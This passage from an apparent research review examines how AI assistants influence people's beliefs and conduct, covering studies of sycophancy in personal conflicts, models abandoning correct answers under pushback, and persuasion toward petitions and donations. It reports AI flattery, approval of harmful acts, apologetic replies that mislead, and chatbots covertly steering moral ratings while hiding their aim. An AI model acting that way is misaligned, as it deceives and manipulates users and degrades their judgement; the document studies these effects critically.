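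These findings conflict less than they seem to. The actor's voice had a clear advantage only over text, and hearing a hint differs from reading it in more ways than human likeness. The Georgia Tech trivia result is a correlation, and people who hear a person in a synthetic voice may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they take advice. The most direct evidence that human likeness can reduce influence comes from moral choices, which aren't factual questions. Location may also matter. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that humanlike design affected trust and engagement differently around the world. Developers have no good reason to expect that a more human voice will make people more likely to heed a factual correction.

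### When the assistant backs down

An assistant can also lose its influence by withdrawing an objection. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 disagreed with a participant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it persuaded them 71 percent of the time if it held its position and 8 percent if it conceded. Some of this gap may reflect participants who argued especially well. Almost all the concessions came when a model was defending a falsehood, so backing down usually helped the participant. But these models had been told to persuade, and ordinary assistants usually are not.

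Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models without such instructions. Each model answered requests for facts, explanations or advice, and a simulated user then rejected the answer without evidence, for instance by saying "That's completely false." Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65 percent, modified it in 18.4 percent, abandoned it in 15.1 percent and replaced it in 1.5 percent. About 96 percent of the initial answers to factual questions were correct, so models that backed down on a fact were nearly always giving up a correct answer.

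GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 percent of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40 percent. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, because the larger models also differed widely. Developers update their models often, so these rankings won't last. Each simulated user objected only once, and more of the models might have abandoned their claims if the users had persisted.

A model's tone didn't reliably show whether it had changed its position. In 85 percent of replies, the models apologised to the user, praised them or otherwise took their side. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but 59 percent of those kept the original claim. When a user disputed a correct date, one model repeated it while appearing to agree with the user: "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." A user could easily take this as a retraction, although Alnasser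 and colleagues didn't test how people read such replies.

### Disputes without an answer key

Results from factual quizzes may overstate how much an assistant influences people on matters of interpretation. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) describes research by Paolo Riva and colleagues in which people conformed more to AI on objective tasks, but more to a human when interpreting images.

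Giving reasons may narrow this gap. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, people conformed more to AI advice with reasons than to AI advice without them, and about as much as they did to other people. However, in the group that faced human influence, 56 percent of spoken answers differed sharply from what the same people wrote on their own forms, compared with less than 3 percent in either AI group. People seem to have often kept their own view while going along with other humans for the sake of appearances, which they had less reason to do with a machine.

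Jones and colleagues are unsure how well their results apply to politics and ethics, where people's views are part of their identity. A similar doubt applies to personal quarrels, where the assistant's style and apparent source may matter more than in a quiz. Quarrels also rarely provide the feedback that taught students to distrust a bad adviser. The user who was angry about the birthday dinner could find out whether the nephew had a fever. But nobody can look up whether the sister "has never cared about anyone but herself", so the user may never discover that an assistant has been consistently wrong about her. An experimenter can measure whether the user adopts the assistant's view of the sister, but can't score that change as a correction or a mistake.

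## Chatbots that tell people they were wrong in a personal conflict

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers give verdicts and vote on one another's comments. Personal conflicts have no official right answer, so Myra Cheng and colleagues used these verdicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They measured how often AI models take the user's side, then ran three experiments on how people react when an assistant approves or disapproves of what they did.

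### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers have since released many newer ones. The researchers gave the models three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a Reddit user or a professional columnist
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose top comment said that the writer was in the wrong
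- 6,560 statements mentioning a potentially harmful act, such as lying about having sent some documents

For the advice requests, Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions. People approved in 39 percent of such replies. The models' approval rates, listed individually in an earlier version of the article, average 87 percent. The article's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", combines this gap with the one for the Reddit posts and is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated it as a relative change, calling a model "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm. A relative increase of that size over people's 39 percent would have brought the models to only 58 percent.

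The measure leaves out replies that took no explicit stance, which were the majority. Across all replies, the models explicitly approved in about 25 percent of cases, roughly twice the rate for people (12 percent). They explicitly disapproved in 3 percent, about a sixth of the rate for people (19 percent). These figures are rougher than the published rates because human checkers often disagreed about whether a reply was neutral or implicitly approving.

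The models had to choose between the forum's two verdicts on each Reddit post, and on average they cleared the writer in 51 percent of cases. The human figure is 0 percent only because Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose top comment condemned the writer. If they had picked posts where it cleared the writer, the human figure would have been 100 percent and the models could only have looked harsher. Choosing at random would also clear about half the writers, so the 51 percent doesn't show by itself whether the models favour users or just judge quarrels poorly.

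A better test is to describe the same quarrel from both sides. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did this with 1,591 quarrels and a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without special instructions, the model cleared both parties in 25 percent of the quarrels. This rose to 63 percent when it was told to put agreement first and fell to 19 percent when it was told to put accuracy first. Sometimes neither party is to blame, but that can't explain why the rate changed so much with the instructions.

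Among the replies that took a stance on the harmful acts, 47 percent approved. Model averages ranged from 22 percent for Qwen to 71 percent for DeepSeek. Cheng and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. GPT-5 took an explicit stance on only 8 percent of the statements, so its approval rate is based on a small and possibly unusual share of its replies.

Approval can be hard to notice. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The information a model already has about the user may also matter. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that context often made models more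 sycophantic, though its effects varied.

Whether the models are more sycophantic than people depends on which people they are compared with. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but raises questions about method. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's main concern, that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They got similar results with paid online raters, but they leave open how friends and relatives would compare. The evidence therefore shows only that these models sided with users more than strangers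 did.

### The same quarrel with two different replies

In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. In one, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news and cries for the rest of the day. Some participants read an AI reply saying he was not in the wrong, because wanting to share joyful news is natural. Others read one saying he was in the wrong and should have told his parents privately at a better time.

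For the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues recruited 800 people who could recall a personal conflict that closely resembled one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Each person discussed their conflict with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. They told both versions to be polite and empathetic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

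Afterwards, participants rated how right their behaviour had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, doing something to make things better or changing something about themselves. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
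|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they knew more about what had happened than the assistant did. In the live chats, the standardised difference was about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair, so people's judgement of themselves shifted more than their intention to act.

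Participants who imagined a quarrel also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent after an approving one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent these messages, and the result does not show whether people act on their intentions in real conflicts.

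In the live chats, the approving assistant brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 percent of its replies, while the disapproving one did so much more often. The experiment therefore can't show whether users changed their minds because the assistant told them they were wrong, or whether some did so because it reminded them how a hurt sibling might feel.

### Warmth and labels

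A friendlier style made no detectable difference to either outcome. In the first experiment, half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine. Among people who read a disapproving reply, the friendly style changed the average feeling of being in the right by 0.15 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.47. The style could have had a small effect, but one far smaller than the two-point difference that the verdict made.

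In the second experiment, participants rated a reply as less trustworthy and lower in quality when a label led them to think an AI had written it, but it still influenced them about as much as one they attributed to a person. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its verdict, though they may have differed from the others in other ways.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with an approving chatbot and tested increasingly explicit labels. Some people saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, some saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and some saw that warning with a description of the harm this can do. The labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Students in the quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues also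 followed an adviser they rated as unreliable.

### Did approval or disapproval move people?

The assistant that Cheng and colleagues call "non-sycophantic" had instructions to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The experiments therefore compare an assistant that always approves with one that always objects, not with the balanced adviser that the label suggests.

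In the live chats, people rated how right they had been at roughly 5.1 on average after approval and 4.1 after disapproval. The experiments can't show how much of that gap came from the approval and how much from the disapproval, because none of the three included a group that got no reply, and participants gave their ratings only afterwards.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. This difficulty is a reason to add a group that gets no reply, or to ask for ratings before the chat as well.

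The missing baseline matters less for estimating the effect of switching from a typical 2025 assistant to one that objects. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the approving assistant. People who switched would therefore probably be about a point less convinced that they had been right.

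Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng, compared an approving assistant with a neutral one in several studies reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (May 2026). For the neutral assistant, GPT-4o wrote a reply and a second step removed any affirming language. In an additional preregistered study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the approving assistant about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective.

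This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval alone produced the effects in *Science*, but it doesn't contradict those effects, because the outcomes differ. For example, a man can feel better about announcing a pregnancy without blaming his sister-in-law for crying. Some participants may also have taken the neutral replies as approval, which would hide a difference.

Two other findings suggest that objections caused at least part of the effect. In a longer trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with an approving assistant felt more certain of their views than people with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with a neutral one. When Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week, confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with an assistant instructed to put accuracy first, compared with 3.6 percent of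 discussions with an ordinary assistant. However, the evidence for differences among all the assistants they tested weakened once they corrected for the number of tests.

Approval also has an effect, though. In another of Ibrahim's studies, 391 people rated an approving assistant higher than a neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). Most likely, both the approving and the objecting replies influenced people in Cheng's experiments, and the objections accounted for a substantial share of the effect.

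It is also unclear whether less willingness to apologise was a bad outcome. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's top comments at least agreed that the user was at fault. For the live chats, Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have a point, and nobody judged who was right. Someone who upset a sibling by keeping a party small may not owe an apology, but the objecting assistant would still have argued that they had behaved unacceptably. The live chats show how much an assistant can influence people, but not which assistant left them with the better view of the conflict.

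### Three weeks of advice

Before testing repeated use, Ibrahim and colleagues ran three shorter studies. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they wanted from an AI or from someone close to them. They wanted more emotional support (d = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from the person than from the AI. In another, with 391 people, an approving assistant gave more of both than a neutral one, but the two did not differ detectably in practical advice.

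A third study asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with one of the two assistants and then imagine raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the approving assistant expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.27). These effects are small, but they suggest an indirect harm, because a person who feels no need to discuss a quarrel further may never hear the objection that a friend would have raised.

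In the main trial, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to an approving, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about questionable steps they had taken or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The assistants had no memory of earlier conversations.

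After each session, participants with the approving assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those with the neutral or challenging one. They may often have intended to go ahead as planned, since an assistant that supports what a user already wants to do is easier to follow. The approving assistant's advice in this trial was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that approval makes people more open to advice.

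Participants also felt better understood by the approving assistant. This feeling grew over the three weeks with both assistants, but more slowly with the neutral one. By the end, people with the approving assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the remaining gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

Their satisfaction with real-world social interactions was slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.26). They did not detectably spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less humble about their own opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends and relatives seem less satisfying once an assistant is nearly as good as they are at making someone feel understood. A statistical analysis fits this explanation, but the researchers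 did not vary how understood people felt independently of other factors.

It is unclear whether approval lowered social satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it, because the researchers tracked satisfaction during the three weeks, and the group without an assistant completed only the first and last surveys. The trial therefore supports the claim that a neutral assistant is better for people's social lives than an approving one, but not that talking to an approving assistant is worse than talking to none.

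### The assistant people choose

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with each of the three assistants, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the approving assistant, compared with the one-third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. The other 45 percent preferred an assistant that did not simply take their side, and those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

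Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference. After the live chats, participants rated the approving assistant about 9 percent higher for quality and 13 percent higher for how likely they were to use it again. Such ratings, given after a single session, are most of the evidence for the "dependence" in the article's title. The other assistant insisted that participants had behaved badly, so some of the preference may be a dislike of persistent criticism.

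Naveed and Fain included an ordinary assistant for comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions, or none, and measured how often its final answers to factual questions were right after a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions.

| Version of the assistant | Correct after pressure | Discussions in which the person's opinion changed |
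|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 36.1% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 37.7% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% |

The most accurate of the four assistants was the least popular. On five-point scales, people gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic assistant, and 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary assistant. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four. Compared with the ordinary assistant, the accurate one moved people about 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the policy statement, though not necessarily away from their own earlier view. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the assistants, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between assistants.

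The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because participants never saw the factual questions and the policy questions had no correct answer. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it. Neither sycophantic version of the assistant scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable.

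Together, these studies point to a problem with relying on assistants to correct their users, which is that people may leave the assistants most likely to disagree with them, and an assistant can't influence people who no longer use it. Developers could easily make their models more critical. According to Stanford University, having a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" is enough. But developers also train models on users' ratings and compete for users, and Cheng and colleagues argue that both practices reward approval of the user.

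None of these experiments measured whether people stop using an assistant in ordinary life. In the three-week trial, dropout did not differ significantly between the assistants, although participants earned a bonus for finishing. Some users may come to value an assistant that warned them against a message they would have regretted, which ratings from the end of a chat would miss.

An assistant that objects may lose less of its users' trust and willingness to return if its tone is warm. In Cheng's first experiment, approving replies scored higher than disapproving ones on willingness to use the assistant again and on moral trust, meaning belief in the assistant's integrity. The gaps were 0.83 and 0.61 points when replies sounded machine-like, but shrank to about 0.26 points and almost nothing when replies sounded friendly, according to the analysis in the earlier version of the article. In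 the published version, only the change in moral trust remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Friendly objections, one of which began by saying that it was important to be honest "as a friend would", shifted people's judgement of the quarrel about as much as colder ones. But each participant read only one reply, about someone else's quarrel, and users might tire of even a friendly assistant that kept telling them they were wrong.

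## Whether changed opinions become changed conduct

Cheng and colleagues measured how willing people were to repair a relationship, but not whether any of them later apologised. Other researchers have gone beyond moral ratings to record what people say they did and, in a few cases, whether they gave a signature or a donation. In these results, an assistant's influence does not shrink as consistently from one step to the next as it did in the invented figures about the birthday message.

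### A covert push on moral ratings

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot that had covert instructions to change their rating. The chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the offender, if the rating was above 5, and harms the participant might have overlooked if it was below 5. It was also told to sound neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. After rating the other four, participants chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

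| Acts | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Not discussed | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot raised low ratings and lowered high ones, both by statistically significant amounts, and the ratings had not returned to their old level after two weeks. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the high and low ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed. These ratings held steady during the session, so drift doesn't explain the immediate change. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ones fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The gap between the two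 therefore narrowed, which gives little support to the suggestion that the chatbot's effect grew with time.

The experiment also lacked a group that discussed the same acts with an even-handed chatbot that had no covert aim. Such a conversation might also move extreme ratings towards the middle.

It is unclear whether participants noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Teng and colleagues conclude that they did not, because participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that talked about pets. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, and the researchers do not report asking participants directly about the chatbot's intentions.

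Participants also rated how severely each offender should be punished, which goes a little beyond judging an act to wanting something done about it. The chatbot had a modest effect on these ratings straight after the conversation (d = 0.31), but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. Changing one moral judgement evidently need not change a related one, though Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality rating.

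### Advice that people say they followed

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a much larger trial of ordinary advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 adults talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5 percent of the hobby group.

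The difference is 16.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 22. So of every 100 people who discussed a personal problem, roughly 76 said yes, and about 60 would probably have said yes after a chat about gardening or chess.

The meaning of the 16-point gap depends on why so many hobbyists said they had followed the chatbot's advice. It gave them about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and trying a new board game is easy. If most of them did follow the advice, the gap shows only that people act on personal advice more often than on tips about a hobby. If many people in both groups said yes to please the researchers, or misremembered, both true rates are lower than reported. Someone who was going to ask for a pay rise anyway would also count as having followed advice to ask for one. So the widely quoted 75 percent doesn't measure the chatbot's effect, and strictly the 16-point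 gap doesn't either. To measure how often the advice caused people to act, the trial would have needed a group with similar problems who received no advice, and a record of whether they took the same steps.

Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share of users who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Telling it to be more specific, or to put safety first, made no detectable difference. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them, although its overall sycophancy score didn't predict whether they followed the advice.

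In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, more than 60 percent of people said they had followed advice that a language model graded as high-stakes, a rate no lower than for trivial advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent did. This result concerns the researchers most, and they interpret it as a failure to be more careful when more is at stake. They may be right, but following high-stakes advice is a mistake only if the advice is bad, and a filter in this trial replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Participants also chose which problems to raise, and few raised very serious ones.

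The actions people reported did little for their well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they hadn't. But this was just as true in the hobby group, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows advice, or who reports following it.

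### Advice from a chatbot that knows the user

Personal information had a small benefit in that trial, but a more personal assistant may not always have more influence. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot on five consecutive days about their relationships. One version was given no information about them. Another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

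After the first session, people with either personalised version reported taking up less of the advice than people with the plain one, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. Reported uptake then rose in every group over the following days, and fastest with the survey-based version. By day five, that group had made up an estimated half, roughly, of its initial deficit.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people felt reactance towards a chatbot that seemed to know them before they had built up any rapport. This explanation fits the survey group better than the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. That chatbot did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the early difference. People may have been reacting to the attempt to personalise replies, regardless of how much information the chatbot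 had about them.

Participants in the UK trial answered questions about the advice weeks later, while those in this study answered on the same day, so both results can be right. A suggestion that seems presumptuous in the evening may still suit the person's life well enough to be useful two weeks later.

The DeepMind study also included one task closer to conduct. After the last session, participants had to submit alternative uses for a household object, believing that their bonus depended partly on whether the uses were plausible. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible. People who had spent the week with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ones than the others did. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones, but this was an exploratory result that the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests.

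### Signing a petition

Self-reports can't show whether people acted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of mother pigs. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, most participants chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this purpose. The others discussed something neutral, such as recycling. To count as having signed, a person had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the campaign and submit the form.

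An assistant can evidently have a large effect on people's conduct while hardly changing their opinions. The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, which is small by the usual convention.

The researchers also tested whether the types of conversation that changed opinions most won the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasive strategies in the second, and found no significant correlation in either (r = 0.05 and r = 0.18). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were so few points to compare. Rough 95 percent intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the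 second, so the researchers could have missed a substantial link. The comparison is also between types of conversation, so it doesn't show whether individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

Two other findings make a better case that opinion and action came apart. One concerns facts. Instructions to pack the conversation with information about the issue were among the most effective for changing opinions, but in the second experiment they won the fewest signatures:

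| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies, chosen freely by the model | +23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | +21.2 |
| Asking for small commitments, then larger ones | +20.6 |
| Information about the issue | +16.2 |

The other four strategies fell between the top and bottom rows. The strong result for planning fits Conner and Norman's distinction between wanting a goal and intending a particular act, though planning did only slightly better than most of the other strategies.

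The assistant changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already thinks that pigs deserve better treatment has little room to change their opinion, but may never have got round to signing anything. The assistant got these people to act on a view they already held, so a study that measured only opinions would have recorded almost no effect on them.

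Signing took little effort, and the researchers made the offer to paid participants right after the conversation. Outside a survey, many people would have closed the chat.

### Giving money away

Participants in the first petition experiment could also donate part of a bonus to the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversations raised the share they donated by 4.9 percentage points, although the model had argued only for signing the petition.

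When an assistant does ask for money, the effect can be much larger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each of 2,888 participants chatted by text with the AI, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI discussing a neutral topic. They weren't told whether their partner was human or AI. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

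Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to the AI and about 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The AI persuaded more people to give (by 6 percentage points) and got larger gifts from those who did. The experiment was in text, which put canvassers at a disadvantage because they usually work face to face. In the same team's experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage over champion debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. That suggests the advantage comes partly from how much the AI can write and how quickly. Opinions moved further in conversations with more factual claims, whether or not the claims were accurate.

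In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The fundraising conversation seems to have prompted a gift at the time without making people more generous later.

Even a single post can have some effect on what people do. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants six short fundraising posts from cancer charities, half written by people and half by a language model, and let them give away a ten-cent bonus. The model's posts raised significantly more in both experiments (658 and 642 people), but the differences were small. Tailoring posts to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity helped in the second experiment, while in the first, posts tailored to the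 wrong kind of reader did worse. Because only ten cents was at stake, the experiments are better evidence of which posts people prefer than of how much they would give up in response.

### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

People asked to sign a petition or donate to charity may already think that doing so is good. An assistant that objects often has a harder task, because it is asking people to give up something they want. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested both advice that encouraged honesty and advice that encouraged lying. Its 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that one in ten of them would be paid, from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for a six. Nobody could identify individual liars, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a group with a clearly higher average must include some.

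Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to claim a high number. Some texts were written by people and some by GPT-J, a small language model released in 2021. Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest didn't make them more honest. The results were the same for human and AI advice, whether or not participants knew which they were reading.

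Leib and colleagues had argued beforehand that advice to break a rule can let people profit without feeling worse about themselves and share the responsibility with the adviser. Advice to be honest offers no such excuse, and following it could cost a participant £2.50. Some participants would also have told the truth without any advice, so there was less room for honesty to increase.

An assistant that objects to a profitable lie is in much the same position as the honest adviser here. The can-tower robot had an easier task, since students lost nothing by sparing its tower. Still, a current assistant might do better than a text of at most 100 words, because it can respond to a person's excuses in a live conversation.

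### Advice from an assistant with no goal

The assistants described so far that changed observed conduct all had a position to argue for. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant without one. Participants entered a lottery with a £97 prize and decided in advance how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone. The model's instructions explained the decision and included a request to stay on topic, but no request to encourage giving.

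| Advice | Average donation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| From another person | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's title goes on to say that neither kind of advice changes incentivised behaviour, which slightly overstates the evidence. A rough interval for the effect of AI advice, compared with no advice, runs from £10 less to £1 more. This rules out an increase as large as the one in the Save the Children experiment, where the AI's effect was about a fifth of the bonus, but not a moderate fall. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one.

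Participants were much more impressed by the AI than their donations suggest. They rated its advice as far more convincing than advice from other people (d = 0.91) and said it had changed their minds slightly more. This is a reason for caution about any study, including the UK trial, that relies on people's own accounts of how advice affected them.

The conversations help to explain the lack of change, since the model mostly agreed with participants and so gave them little reason to change their plans. When Maier and colleagues asked the model on its own how to split the £97, it gave all of it to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost exactly what human advisers suggested. It affirmed participants' plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone.

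Yet an agreeable assistant with no goal can affect choices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, many with money at stake, including investing, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Before each choice, participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one, or decided straight away.

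The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, even though it offered 63 percent more arguments for each person's leaning than against it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would drive those choices apart. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. People became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, and the more sycophantic chatbot, which offered fewer opposing arguments, left choices about as far apart as they were without a conversation.

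This result also bears on the moral ratings in Hong Kong. If an ordinary conversation pulls people away from their first leaning, a chatbot with no instructions to persuade might have produced some of the change that Teng and colleagues attribute to covert persuasion.

### Why the results differ

The two studies in which the assistant had no goal conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Maier and colleagues tested whether advice changed the average donation, while Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether it changed the gap between people who leaned in different directions. If a chatbot persuades generous people to give a little less and stingy people to give a little more, the gap shrinks but the average can stay the same.

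The contrast with the petition and fundraising experiments is harder to explain, because those experiments differ from the lottery in several ways at once.

| Study | What people did | What was at stake | Contact with the adviser | Adviser's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Signed or declined | Name, email address and a little time | About 7 minutes | A signature | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signing |
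| Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising | Gave from a bonus | £1 | About 10 minutes | A donation | About 21p more given |
| Leib and colleagues | Reported a die roll | Up to £2.50 | At most 100 words | Lying or honesty | More lying, but no more honesty |
| Maier and colleagues | Split a possible prize | £97 if they won | About 4 minutes | None | No significant change in the average |
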